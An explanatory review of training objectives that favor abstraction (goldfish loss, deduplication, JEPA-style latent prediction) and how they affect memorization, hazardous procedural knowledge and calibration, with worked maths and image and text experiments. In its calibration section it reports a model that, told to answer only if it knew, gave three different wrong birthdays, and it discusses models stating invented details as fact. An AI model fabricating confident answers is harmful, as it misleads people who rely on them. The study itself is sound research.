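# Abstraction-favoring training objectives and their effects on hazardous knowledge and honesty

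## What does it mean for a training objective to favor abstraction?

A language model is a program that learns to write by processing a very large collection of text. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps to improve a score. The training objective is the rule that computes this score. Usually a lower score is better, and the score is then called a loss. A model tends to retain whatever helps lower its loss, so the choice of objective affects what it retains from the text. An objective favors abstraction when it rewards a model for learning the general structure of its data and gives little or no reward for learning the exact details.

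Researchers have tried such objectives to protect privacy and copyright and to improve reasoning. They may also matter for safety. Instructions for doing something dangerous depend on exact details, so a model that never stored those details might be harder to misuse. But it might still produce details and get them wrong.

### What next-token prediction rewards

Almost all of today's language models start from next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. As Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, set it out, the probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token:

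P(text) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". Training raises this product for the texts in the collection by lowering the cross-entropy, the average of −log P(actual next token) over all tokens. With natural logarithms, −log P is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.5, 6.9 for a probability of 0.001, and 0 for a probability of 1.

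Suppose the collection contains this line from a bread recipe: "Let the dough prove somewhere warm for ninety minutes, then bake it at 230 °C until it is as brown as a saddle." Dough rises as it proves because yeast ferments sugar and gives off gas, and yeast works faster in warmth. A model that has learned this might raise its probability for "warm" from 0.4 to 0.8, which lowers the loss by 0.69. Few bakers compare a loaf to a saddle, so a model with only general knowledge might give "saddle" a probability of 0.001. A model that has memorized the line might give it 0.9, which lowers the loss by 6.8. On this line, memorizing the simile lowers the loss about ten times as much as understanding fermentation does. The formula has no term for importance, so it gives "saddle" the same weight as "230".

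Over the whole collection, understanding yeast reduces the loss more than memorizing the simile does, because it helps with every bread recipe, while the simile helps only when this line appears again. So next-token prediction also rewards abstraction, and models trained this way do form abstractions. Wyatt and colleagues point to studies that found representations of whole people and places inside ordinary language models, and to one that could predict tokens two or three positions ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J-6B. Next-token prediction differs from abstraction-favoring objectives in degree, because any detail that general knowledge fails to predict still adds to the loss, and memorizing the detail removes that loss.

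A model that has memorized enough detail from a training passage can continue it word for word when given the beginning. This is called verbatim memorization, and it requires the model to be nearly certain of every token. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) calculate that a model that assigns a probability of 0.999 to each of 256 successive tokens will reproduce all 256 of them 77% of the time. At 0.99 per token, the figure would be under 8%.

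### Three ways to weaken the reward for detail

In latent prediction, the model predicts a representation of the data and never has to reproduce the raw pixels or tokens, a task called reconstruction. An encoder, which is a network or part of one, turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation or embedding. Ideally, inputs with similar content get similar numbers. A predictor takes the embedding of one piece of data and guesses the embedding of another piece, which it cannot see. The loss measures how far the guess is from the target. The best-known family of such methods is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA might take one cookbook's account of the loaf and predict the embedding of another's. If the encoder leaves no trace of "saddle" in the embedding, the loss does not penalize the model for missing that word. It is harder to say whether the encoder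 leaves a trace of "230". *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) applies the idea to language models, using pairs such as a description in English and the code that matches it. It adds a JEPA term, labelled "abstraction capabilities", to the ordinary next-token term, labelled "generative capabilities". Wyatt and colleagues list this method among architectures that sidestep token-by-token prediction. That seems wrong, because the next-token term still penalizes a missed word as much as it did before.

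Another approach keeps next-token prediction but removes the reward for complete recitation. The goldfish loss of Hans and colleagues leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the loss. If the selection includes "ninety", this line doesn't train the model to write "ninety" there. The model has to predict the word from what it has learned about bread in general, and if it predicts wrongly, its output is no longer an exact copy. The selection ignores meaning, so it drops numbers as well as similes, but the model may well still learn a number from other recipes that word it differently.

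Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text, changes the data rather than the loss formula. It still acts like a change of objective, because the loss is averaged over the whole collection. A passage that occurs n times has n times the weight of one that occurs once, until deduplication removes the extra copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a common training collection of web pages. Models trained on the deduplicated text emitted memorized passages about ten times less often. If five hundred websites had copied the saddle recipe, deduplication would remove most of the reason to learn the simile, but 230 °C would remain wherever another baker had stated it in different words.

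### Wording, facts and principles

A model could retain three levels of information from the bread example. The first is the exact wording of the sentence, including the saddle. The second is the specific facts or values, ninety minutes and 230 °C. The third is the general principle, which the sentence doesn't state: yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, and the gluten in the dough traps the gas. Each level needs a different test. An evaluator can test for the wording by giving the model the first half of the sentence and seeing whether it supplies the rest. A test for the facts is to ask how hot the oven should be without supplying a recipe, so that the model has to answer from its weights alone, which is called closed-book recall. One possible test for the principle is to ask what happens to the dough in a cold kitchen.

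A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. It could recite the line but fail the test about the cold kitchen, or explain yeast perfectly but give the wrong temperature. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, place facts between the other two levels. That Paris is the capital of France is a specific piece of information, but it isn't tied to any specific sentence. To support this ordering, they ranked components of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights by how widely they were used across the training data, then deleted the narrowly used ones in a few layers. Recitation fell to 3–16% of its former level, while closed-book recall kept 74–86% and logical reasoning 95–106%. When given the source text, the model kept 93–99% of its score on factual questions, so the deletion damaged its stored facts much more than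 its ability to use facts. Arithmetic fits the ordering badly, since it kept only 66–74%, less than closed-book recall. The experiment also edited a finished model, so it shows that the levels can be separated, but not whether a training objective would separate them in the same way.

Experiments that change the training loss give coarser evidence. Hans and colleagues found that a model trained with the standard loss reproduced passages exactly in 85% of cases, while one trained with the goldfish loss never did. On a measure that compares meaning instead of wording, the goldfish model's continuations still scored 75%, against 97% for standard training and 5% for a model that had never seen the passages, so it kept much of the meaning without the exact wording. The measure gives little evidence about whether specific details survived, because a paraphrase of a bread recipe that wrongly gives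 the oven temperature as 200 °C could score nearly as well as one with the right temperature.

A training objective can favor abstraction without making the model lose facts. In *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stream of facts, one batch at a time, without returning to earlier batches. On the first pass over a batch, the loss gave equal weight to the original text and to a copy with the names masked. For example, the model saw both "Sarah is John's mother" and the same relation between two unnamed people. Up to four further passes used only the original text. The model forgot less than it did with ordinary training, and it was better at inferring relations that the text left out, such as that two children of one mother are siblings. The later passes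 helped it keep the facts, because they rewarded learning the details.

Some details, such as phone numbers and passwords, can't be paraphrased, so a model that loses their exact wording also loses the information.

### Hazardous knowledge and procedural detail

Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used measure of it, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The paper divides knowledge into general science (which a model should keep), expert knowledge close to a hazard, and the hazardous information itself. The questions test only the expert knowledge, as a proxy for hazardous information that nobody wants to publish. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need. A model with a high score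 is not necessarily dangerous, because it may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

Working sequences depend on procedural detail, meaning specific quantities, conditions, order of steps and fixes. For bread, that includes the ninety minutes, the 230 °C and what to do when the dough fails to rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that protocols for dangerous work may already be public, and that AI systems can add more detailed and better tailored help, including troubleshooting. It cites a study in which language models outscored 94% of the experts who took the same test on troubleshooting virology protocols.

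Li and colleagues classify knowledge by subject, whereas wording, facts and principles differ in level of detail, and the two classifications do not match. An oven temperature is a fine detail but harmless, while in some dangerous procedure the principle might be the hardest part to learn. An objective that discards fine detail treats a dangerous quantity the same way as the correct dose of a medicine.

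### Calibration and fabrication

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it states or implies match how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Models tend to be well calibrated right after next-token training, because correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low reduces the cross-entropy.

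A fabrication, more often called a hallucination, is a specific, plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Good calibration does not rule this out. Suppose a model has lost a recipe's proving time and divides its probability evenly between 60, 90 and 120 minutes. If each is right a third of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated. But it has to put one number in the recipe, and the reader sees "60 minutes" with no sign of doubt. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the theory of hallucination, restates a result that a calibrated model fabricates at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from its training data. The model can avoid fabricating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it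 does not know.

### A hope and a worry

The hope is that a model which keeps principles but loses details is safer. It could still teach fermentation or immunology, but it could not supply the numbers and fixes that a dangerous procedure depends on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested a closely related idea, that a model which never learned unsafe knowledge is much harder to turn to harmful use. It used data filtering, which removes documents from the training data by subject, so its results are only indirect evidence about this hope. But the same design would work well for testing the hope directly, by training matched models from scratch and scoring proxies for hazardous knowledge separately from general ability.

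On that design, the hope gains support if an abstraction-favoring objective lowers the hazard score well below that of a matched next-token model while general ability holds. If general ability falls along with the hazard score, the model is just weaker. The hope fails if only recitation drops, since a paraphrased procedure works as well as a quoted one. It also fails if the model can work the details out again from the principles. A model may not even need to remember the details, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question.

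Direct tests on dangerous procedures are scarce. Researchers who run them risk violating security laws and weapons treaties, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so they often measure how much models help with similar but harmless tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals or culturing low-risk bacteria. This substitution may be less of a problem here than usual, because a model trained on an objective that treats all subjects alike should lose the details of harmless and harmful procedures at about the same rate if both are equally rare in the training data.

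The worry is that the model will invent details it hasn't learned. An invented quantity might frustrate someone following a dangerous procedure, but the same habit would mislead a nurse who asks about a dose. Researchers can test for this by asking matched models, trained with and without the objective, the same closed-book questions and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The worry is justified if the model trained with the objective gives wrong answers to questions the other model gets right. If it abstains on those questions instead, it has lost knowledge without becoming less honest. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish between these outcomes. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer.

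## What does predicting representations lead a model to discard?

A JEPA can ignore the saddle in the bread recipe only if its encoder leaves the saddle out of the embedding. The loss doesn't specify which features to keep, and training adjusts the encoder and predictor together, so researchers have used mathematics and experiments to work out what the embedding contains. Most of this work uses images rather than text.

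### The JEPA loss, step by step

I-JEPA, which Assran (2023), in *Self Supervised Learning From Images With a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, introduced, is the standard version for images. One training step on a photograph goes like this:

1. Software hides several blocks of the photograph. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, follow I-JEPA's procedure and hide four blocks, each covering 15–20% of the image.
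2. The context encoder turns the visible part into an embedding, c.
3. The target encoder turns a hidden block into an embedding, t.
4. The predictor, g, takes c and a marker z that gives the position of the hidden block, and outputs a guess at t.
5. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the target, averaged over the training examples:

L = E‖g(c, z) − sg(t)‖²

E means the average, and the double bars mean the length of the difference between two lists of numbers. The term sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means the software treats t as a fixed list of numbers when it computes the weight update. The update therefore changes the context encoder and the predictor but not the target encoder.

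After each step, the target encoder's weights instead become 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the context encoder's weights. This makes the target encoder a slow-moving average of the context encoder over very roughly the last 250 steps. Giakoumoglou and colleagues gradually raise the 99.6% to 100% during training, so the target encoder eventually stops changing.

### Collapse

This loss has a trivial solution, called collapse. If the encoders give every image the same embedding, the predictor can always output that embedding, and the loss is zero even though the embedding contains no information about the image. A reconstruction model can't reach a low loss this way because its targets are pixels, which differ from image to image.

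Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the loss by moving the targets toward the predictions, which easily leads to collapse. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the unequal treatment of the two encoders as central to preventing this. But the trivial solution still exists, and the method doesn't directly control how the embeddings spread out. Other methods control this more directly. Contrastive methods push apart the embeddings of different images. VICReg, which several of the memorization experiments use, penalizes any number in the embedding that hardly varies between images and any pair of numbers that carry the same information.

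*LeJEPA* (2025) compares the design of such safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". It argues that degenerate embeddings can still fully satisfy some of them, and that others require a lot of computation or are sensitive to small changes in the set-up. Its method replaces the moving-average encoder with a penalty that pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction.

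These safeguards all require the embeddings to vary across inputs, but none specifies which features of the input the embeddings should encode, so an encoder that recorded only the pattern on the tablecloth could satisfy them.

### Why unpredictable detail raises the loss

Many different targets can occur with the same context. Let m(c) be the average of all the targets that occur with context c, counting the position of the hidden block as part of the context. For any prediction p,

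‖p − t‖² = ‖p − m(c)‖² + ‖t − m(c)‖² − 2(p − m(c)) · (t − m(c))

The last term disappears when we average over the targets for a given context, because t − m(c) averages to zero and p − m(c) stays the same. That leaves

E‖p − t‖² = E‖p − m(c)‖² + E‖t − m(c)‖²

The predictor can reduce the first term to zero by predicting the conditional mean, m(c), but it cannot reduce the second term, which is the variance of the targets given the context.

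Suppose a baker tosses a coin for each roll on a tray to decide between poppy and sesame seeds. A JEPA sees a photograph of the tray with one roll hidden, and the encoder represents poppy as +1 and sesame as −1. The other rolls give no clue. If the predictor outputs p, its average loss is

½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)² = p² + 1

The best prediction is 0, which matches neither kind of seed, and the loss is 1.

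A reconstruction model has the same problem with pixels. Its best output is a roll covered in a blur of both seeds, and some loss remains however good the model becomes. But a JEPA also learns its targets. If the encoder represents both kinds of seed as 0, the predictor is always right and the loss falls from 1 to 0. To avoid collapse, the encoder then has to use that number for something else, such as the shape of the tray, which the visible part of the photograph shows.

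Because of the stop-gradient, no update directly moves the two targets together, so they have to merge more slowly, through changes in the context encoder. Information about the seeds on the visible rolls doesn't help the predictor with the hidden roll, so training doesn't push the context encoder to keep it. If the context encoder loses this information, the target encoder soon does too, because its weights are a moving average of the context encoder's.

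Giakoumoglou and colleagues give the example of a street scene whose hidden region could contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. They replace the fixed marker z with a random variable, so their predictor can produce several different completions instead of one average. In principle this should weaken the pressure to merge the alternatives, because z can encode some of the difference between them. A second term in their loss penalizes excess information in z.

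### Which features survive

*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly how this happens in a simplified model. The networks are linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds, and every feature of the data is independent of the others. Each feature has a covariance, λ, which measures how strongly its visible and hidden values vary together, and a regression coefficient, ρ, which is λ divided by the variance of the visible value. Features that account for more of the image's overall variation have a larger λ. A noisy feature has a low ρ because much of its variation is unrelated to the hidden part.

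Let w be the strength with which an encoder with L layers represents a feature. During training, w changes at these rates:

JEPA: dw/dt = λw^(3 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

Reconstruction: dw/dt = λw^(2 − 1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

(Here t is training time.) In each equation, the first term strengthens the feature and the second weakens it. The equations differ only by an extra factor of w in the JEPA's first term, which appears because the target has also passed through the encoder. When the encoder represents a feature weakly, the feature is also weak in the target, so predicting it reduces the loss less. In reconstruction, the feature is at full strength in the target from the start.

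Training settles where the two terms are equal, which gives w = ρ^L for a JEPA and w = ρ^(L/(L+1)) for reconstruction. In a five-layer JEPA, a fairly clean feature with ρ = 0.9 ends up with w = 0.59, about 19 times the 0.03 of a noisy feature with ρ = 0.5. Under reconstruction, the two values are 0.92 and 0.56. Adding layers widens the JEPA's gap until only the most predictive feature remains. Real networks don't become that extreme, so the formula is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

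Models trained with the two objectives also learn features in a different order. Littwin and colleagues trained both on data in which the features with the largest covariance were also the noisiest. The reconstruction model learned these features first, and the JEPA learned them last. If training stops early, the two models may have learned almost entirely different features.

Reconstruction is therefore also biased toward whatever accounts for the most variation in the pixels, so it can be slow to learn small but useful details. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that a part of the image data with only 20% of the pixel variance was enough to classify images with 55% accuracy, and that reconstruction learns such features last. A JEPA could learn a small detail sooner than a reconstruction model if the detail was easy to predict.

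What counts as predictable depends partly on the people who design the training task. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, studied a close relative of the JEPA that has no predictor. It takes two altered copies of an image, called views, and trains the encoder to give them the same embedding. The alterations might be crops, added noise or changes of colour. For linear encoders they found an exact solution, and when the features are independent it has a simple reading. If a feature has variance v between images and the alterations add variance a, the encoder ranks it by

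v / (v + a)

and keeps the features at the top of the list. A feature that the alterations never touch scores 1, however useless it is. If the views differ randomly in colour, the colour of the crust gets a low score, and the encoder will tend to discard the one thing that tells a baker whether the bread is "as brown as a saddle".

Van Assel and colleagues then studied images that contain irrelevant noise. With enough data, a model can learn to ignore the noise through supervised training, where people supply the correct labels. Models trained by reconstruction or joint embedding can do this only if the alterations resemble the noise closely enough, even with unlimited data. Reconstruction needs a closer resemblance as the noise gets stronger, while the requirement for joint embedding levels off. So reconstruction does better when the noise is weak, and joint embedding does better when it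 is strong.

Experiments with deep networks were consistent with the mathematics, at least for strong noise. As the corruption of ImageNet photographs went from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, a reconstruction method, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which are joint-embedding methods. This robustness is useful if the designers have chosen the right things to ignore, but the mathematics provides no separate way to test whether they have.

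Models trained to predict representations do not always discard fine detail. Assran found that I-JEPA classified images better than pixel reconstruction did, and that it counted objects and estimated depth better than methods based on altered views. The number of rolls on a tray, for example, is fairly specific, but a model can often predict it from part of the tray.

### Predictable is different from important

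The baker's coin toss doesn't matter much unless a customer is allergic to sesame. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) tested a case like this using an artificial environment where a feature is impossible to predict but essential for making the right decision.

Each image was a grid of 12 by 12 pixels. A 3 by 3 patch in the corner took one of two values at random at each step, while the background changed in a completely regular way. An agent received a reward only if its action matched the patch. Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six different objectives, then froze it and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the patch's value from the embedding. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

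The probe scored 1.00 with the reconstruction encoder and 0.51 with the JEPA encoder. Three other JEPA variants, which used the agent's actions in different ways, each scored 0.52. The embeddings still held plenty of varied information about the background, so they had not collapsed, but they had lost the patch, even though it covered a sixteenth of the image and any encoder could easily have represented it. In a second environment with different images, the JEPA and reconstruction encoders each got the same score as in the first. Two of the variants that used actions reached about 0.60 there, with large differences between runs.

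Pendharkar also varied how often the patch kept its value from one step to the next, without changing its importance to the agent. In a version with larger images, JEPA accuracy was 0.61 when the patch was random and 1.00 when it never changed. Reconstruction scored 1.00 throughout. So JEPA had lost the patch because it was unpredictable, regardless of its importance.

Enlarging the embedding from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised JEPA accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56, even though 1,024 numbers should be ample for an image of 144 pixels. Training with reward labels worked much better. Accuracy reached 0.77 with labels on 2% of the steps and 1.00 with labels on 5%. Pendharkar says that 2% is enough to recover the feature, which is generous because 0.77 is just over the paper's own threshold of 0.75. With all the labels, the encoder kept the features that affected the reward and dropped the rest.

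Predictable features may be more likely to be kept, but one result suggests that an encoder can drop them anyway. In some runs the agent's action controlled the patch. One variant gave that action to the predictor, which should have made the patch predictable, but accuracy was still only 0.51.

These environments are tiny, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often the problem occurs in natural data or large models. They do show that the objective has no built-in preference for important features. The objective also doesn't depend on whether a feature is dangerous, so it doesn't push a JEPA to drop a dangerous quantity sooner than a harmless one that is equally hard to predict.

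The model may even benefit from keeping the dangerous quantity. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) reply to Pendharkar that a JEPA selects features in sets. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random. Its next colour is unpredictable, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. If the encoder represents the cyclist, it may be worth representing the light as well.

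They prove that, under ideal training, the encoder keeps the set of features S whose current values Y_now(S) carry the most information about the same features' next values:

I(Y_now(S); Y_next(S))

The embedding must hold a certain amount of information, which limits the sets of features it can encode. An unpredictable feature adds uncertainty to the set because its next value is unknown, but it can still be worth encoding if it reduces uncertainty about other features. Pendharkar's random patch affected nothing else in the image, so by this account encoding it would only have added uncertainty. The theory also applies to an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, in which a JEPA encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball.

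To test the theory, Levy and colleagues made collages of two photographs and a coloured light. The light changed at random, but they varied how often it determined which photograph would be replaced next. The more often it did, the better a probe could read the light from the embedding, even though the light remained unpredictable. In another test, with two pairs of photographs, they strengthened the link between the photographs in one pair. The encoder then represented that pair better and the other pair worse, although nothing about the other pair had changed. So whether a JEPA keeps a detail can depend on unrelated material in its training data.

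Procedural details are more like the traffic light than Pendharkar's patch, because they have consequences almost by definition. An oven temperature, for example, affects how the crust turns out. If the training data also show the consequences, a JEPA's training favors keeping the details, which counts against the hope that it would lose them. This effect is weaker if the data only list instructions and never describe results.

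Their evidence also comes from toy images. The embedding had only three numbers, to make the features compete for space, and the experiments tested the direction of each effect but did not estimate its size in a large model. Competition for space is also hard to reconcile with Pendharkar's finding that the patch was still lost in a very large embedding.

Levy and colleagues found that adding a loss for reconstructing just one photograph could also improve the encoder's representation of another photograph that the first helped predict. They tested this with only one random seed. If the result holds more widely, adding some reconstruction to a JEPA could bring back more detail than the designers intended.

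### Models that memorize individual images

The evidence so far suggests that joint-embedding models drop details that don't help with prediction, but some can memorize arbitrary details of individual training images. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) took a crop showing only water from a training photograph of a black swan on a lake. They could recover the black swan from the model's embedding of that crop. With a similar crop from a photograph the model had not trained on, they could infer only that the photograph probably contained some kind of waterbird.

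A model might guess "waterbird" from water because the two often go together. To separate memorization from this kind of correlation, Meehan and colleagues trained two models in the same way on different sets of ImageNet photographs, A and B. Both models could use correlations, but only the one trained on set A could have memorized photographs from that set. The researchers cropped a piece of background that excluded the main object from a photograph in set A and computed the crop's embedding with each model. They then found the 100 photographs with the most similar embeddings in a third, public set, and took the most common label among them as the model's guess at the missing object.

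With VICReg, the model trained on A guessed correctly for nearly 95% of the 1% of photographs on which it was most confident, well above the other model's accuracy. Over the whole set, after 1,000 passes through the data, only the model trained on A was right for more than 15% of photographs, and only the other model was right for under 5%, presumably by chance. Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorized at least 10% of its training set in this sense. The embeddings could also hold more than the label. From background alone, the researchers recovered whether a badger was European or American, a distinction that the ImageNet labels don't make.

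The main measure of memorization was the gap in accuracy between the two models on their most confident fifth of the photographs. This gap grew from under 10% to over 30% as training went from 250 to 1,000 passes. Larger models memorized more, but increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs made almost no difference. The usual check for overfitting, which compares accuracy on training and test images, did not detect this memorization.

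It is less clear how far this applies to JEPAs, because memorization varied greatly between methods. VICReg and Barlow Twins memorized the most. BYOL, which like I-JEPA uses a predictor and a moving-average target encoder, was among the lowest and memorized no more than an ordinary supervised classifier. Most of VICReg's memorization was in the last layers of its projector, a small extra network that people usually remove after training. The main network showed almost none by this measure, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from main networks with low memorization scores. In SimCLR, a contrastive method, the main network memorized about as much as the projector.

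Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, wanted a measure that needed no labels. They compared encoders f, trained with a particular image x, with encoders g, trained without it. If x′ and x″ are two altered copies of the image, and d is the distance between two embeddings, the memorization score is

m(x) = E[d(g(x′), g(x″))] − E[d(f(x′), f(x″))]

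An image's score is high when an encoder trained on it gives its altered copies much more similar embeddings than an encoder trained without it does. An easy image scores low because both encoders give its copies similar embeddings. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 means no memorization and 1 is the maximum.

On ImageNet, DINO averaged 0.309 and the reconstruction method MAE averaged 0.271. MAE scored higher on the measure from Meehan and colleagues, at 21.3% compared with 20.1% for DINO. Both differences are small, and they give little support to the idea that predicting representations prevents memorization of individual images.

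The images with the highest scores were unusual ones, such as oddly written digits. Wang and colleagues argue that memorizing them helps the model with new tasks. When they removed the 20,000 most memorized images from the ImageNet training data of an MAE model and retrained it, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.5%. Removing 20,000 random images instead lowered it to 67.6%. This gap of about one percentage point may have another explanation, because unusual images contain information that the rest of the data lacks. Removing them should therefore lower accuracy more whether or not the model memorizes them. In one of their experiments, memorization kept rising long after accuracy had levelled off, so at least some of it seems to bring no benefit. The removal experiment also used a reconstruction model, which makes it weaker evidence about JEPAs.

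### How both findings can be true

An encoder can discard a kind of detail in general and still memorize particular cases, as the tray of rolls shows. Across all possible trays, the visible rolls give no information about the hidden one, so the best prediction is 0 and the loss is 1. But a training set contains a limited number of photographs, and the model sees each one many times. If one tray has a scorch mark in the corner and its hidden roll always has poppy seeds, a large enough network can learn to predict +1 from the scorch mark. For that photograph, the conditional mean is exactly +1, the variance is 0, and the loss falls to 0 without the encoder merging poppy and sesame.

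Merging the two kinds of seed and memorizing each tray are therefore alternative ways to lower the training loss, but only merging also lowers the loss on new photographs. After merging, the loss on a new tray is still 0. Memorizing the training trays doesn't help a model predict a new one. If the model predicts +1 or −1 at random, its loss is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The cautious prediction of 0 would give a loss of only 1.

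The two lines of experiments also measured different things. Pendharkar's probes read the patch from new images, so they would have missed any memory of particular training images. Training was also shorter in Pendharkar's experiments, at about 26 passes through the data, compared with as many as 1,000 for Meehan and colleagues. Meehan and colleagues found that memorization grew with every increase in training time.

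Repeating a document in the training data has much the same effect as making extra training passes over it. If text behaves like images, a model could lose most hazardous details but retain those in an unusual document that appears many times. An evaluator who tested only new examples, as Pendharkar did, would not find the retained details.

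## Can language models be trained this way, and do they then remember less?

Most of the evidence that latent prediction discards detail comes from images. In the most direct test on text so far, an encoder trained by latent prediction alone learned almost nothing useful. Most methods that work on text keep a loss on the exact tokens, which still rewards the model for capturing detail. No published experiment appears to have tested whether these methods make a model memorize less of its pretraining text.

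### Why text is harder than images

Suppose a recipe says to bake a loaf until it is "as brown as a ___", where the missing word could be "berry", "nut" or "chestnut". A next-token model can divide its probability among all three, but a JEPA's best prediction is the average of their embeddings, which probably isn't the embedding of any word.

Dinh and Vo (2026) argue in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* that this is why JEPAs work well on images, video and audio but have not become a standard way to train text encoders. In a photograph, the area around a hidden patch usually narrows down what the patch can contain, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about texture, though the tray of poppy and sesame rolls was an exception. In text, several quite different words often fit the same gap.

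They prove a lower limit on the loss in such cases. If m fillings each have a probability of at least α, and the embeddings of any two are at least a distance Δ apart, then even a perfect predictor has a loss of at least

α² · m(m − 1) · Δ² / 2

For four equally likely words whose embeddings are one unit apart, this limit is 0.375. As with the two kinds of seed, the encoder can lower it by giving the four words nearly the same embedding. Merging words this way does little harm to a simile, but "sixty", "ninety" and "a hundred and twenty" can also fill the same gap in a recipe, so the encoder can merge them too. The hope that a model will lose dangerous quantities depends on this merging, but nothing in the loss stops the merging before the embeddings collapse.

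The mathematics is less conclusive about the difference between text and images. The proof that collapse raises the loss on images assumes that the targets vary from image to image, while the matching proof for text allows the targets to merge. If image targets could also merge, collapse would bring the loss to zero for images too. So the proofs explain why ambiguity encourages collapse, but they assume that images are less ambiguous than text.

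### Training on text without a token loss

Dinh and Vo tested the argument by building T-JEPA, which applies I-JEPA's procedure to text. It hides between one and five short spans in each sentence and predicts their embeddings. They trained it on 100,000 English sentences from C4, and trained an I-JEPA on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Both models made 15 passes through their data with the same learning-rate schedule, although the encoders had different standard designs. T-JEPA failed in this order:

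1. A measure of how well the visible text identified the hidden target levelled off early at a low value. The same measure kept rising for I-JEPA.
2. The embeddings of different plausible fillings stayed apart. By step 9,340 of training, their variance was about twice the figure for I-JEPA.
3. At that step, the loss on held-out sentences jumped and the training loss became erratic.
4. The embeddings of held-out sentences then collapsed. Their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, fell from about 4.66 to 1.57.

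The order matters because Dinh and Vo want to show that ambiguity caused the collapse. If the embeddings had collapsed first, that alone would explain why they carried so little information about the target. The repeat runs make the order less certain because the embeddings in them look nearly collapsed from the start. Dinh and Vo trained T-JEPA five more times on different samples of sentences. The effective rank was close to its minimum for the first five passes, rose for a while and then fell again, while the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction for most of training.

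The comparison of variances is also uneven. For text, Dinh and Vo used a language model to fill the gap in 16 different ways. For images, they added slight noise to the same photograph, so the image figure measures how sensitive the encoder is to noise and would miss a real alternative such as poppy or sesame. It's also unclear whether the image model trained well, since its embeddings had 1,280 dimensions but their effective rank ended between 4.7 and 4.85.

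The results on other tasks are clearer. In separate runs, Dinh and Vo trained several encoders on 3 million sentences, froze them and tested their embeddings. One task was to tell whether an IMDB film review was positive. Another, SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The encoders included BERT, which learns by assigning probabilities to masked words, and others trained with the joint-embedding methods Barlow Twins and BYOL.

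| Encoder | How training altered the text | IMDB accuracy | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | masked words | 81.91% | 59.72% |
| Barlow Twins | masked words | 64.34% | 45.55% |
| BYOL | replaced words | 61.77% | 43.99% |
| BYOL | masked words | 50.23% | 34.28% |
| T-JEPA | masked words | 50.02% | 33.34% |
| Guessing | none | 50% | 33.3% |

T-JEPA did no better than guessing. It also scored zero on two search benchmarks, FEVER and MS MARCO, where BERT placed 39% and 34% of the relevant documents among its top 100 results. The zero on FEVER means little, because every encoder except BERT scored zero there.

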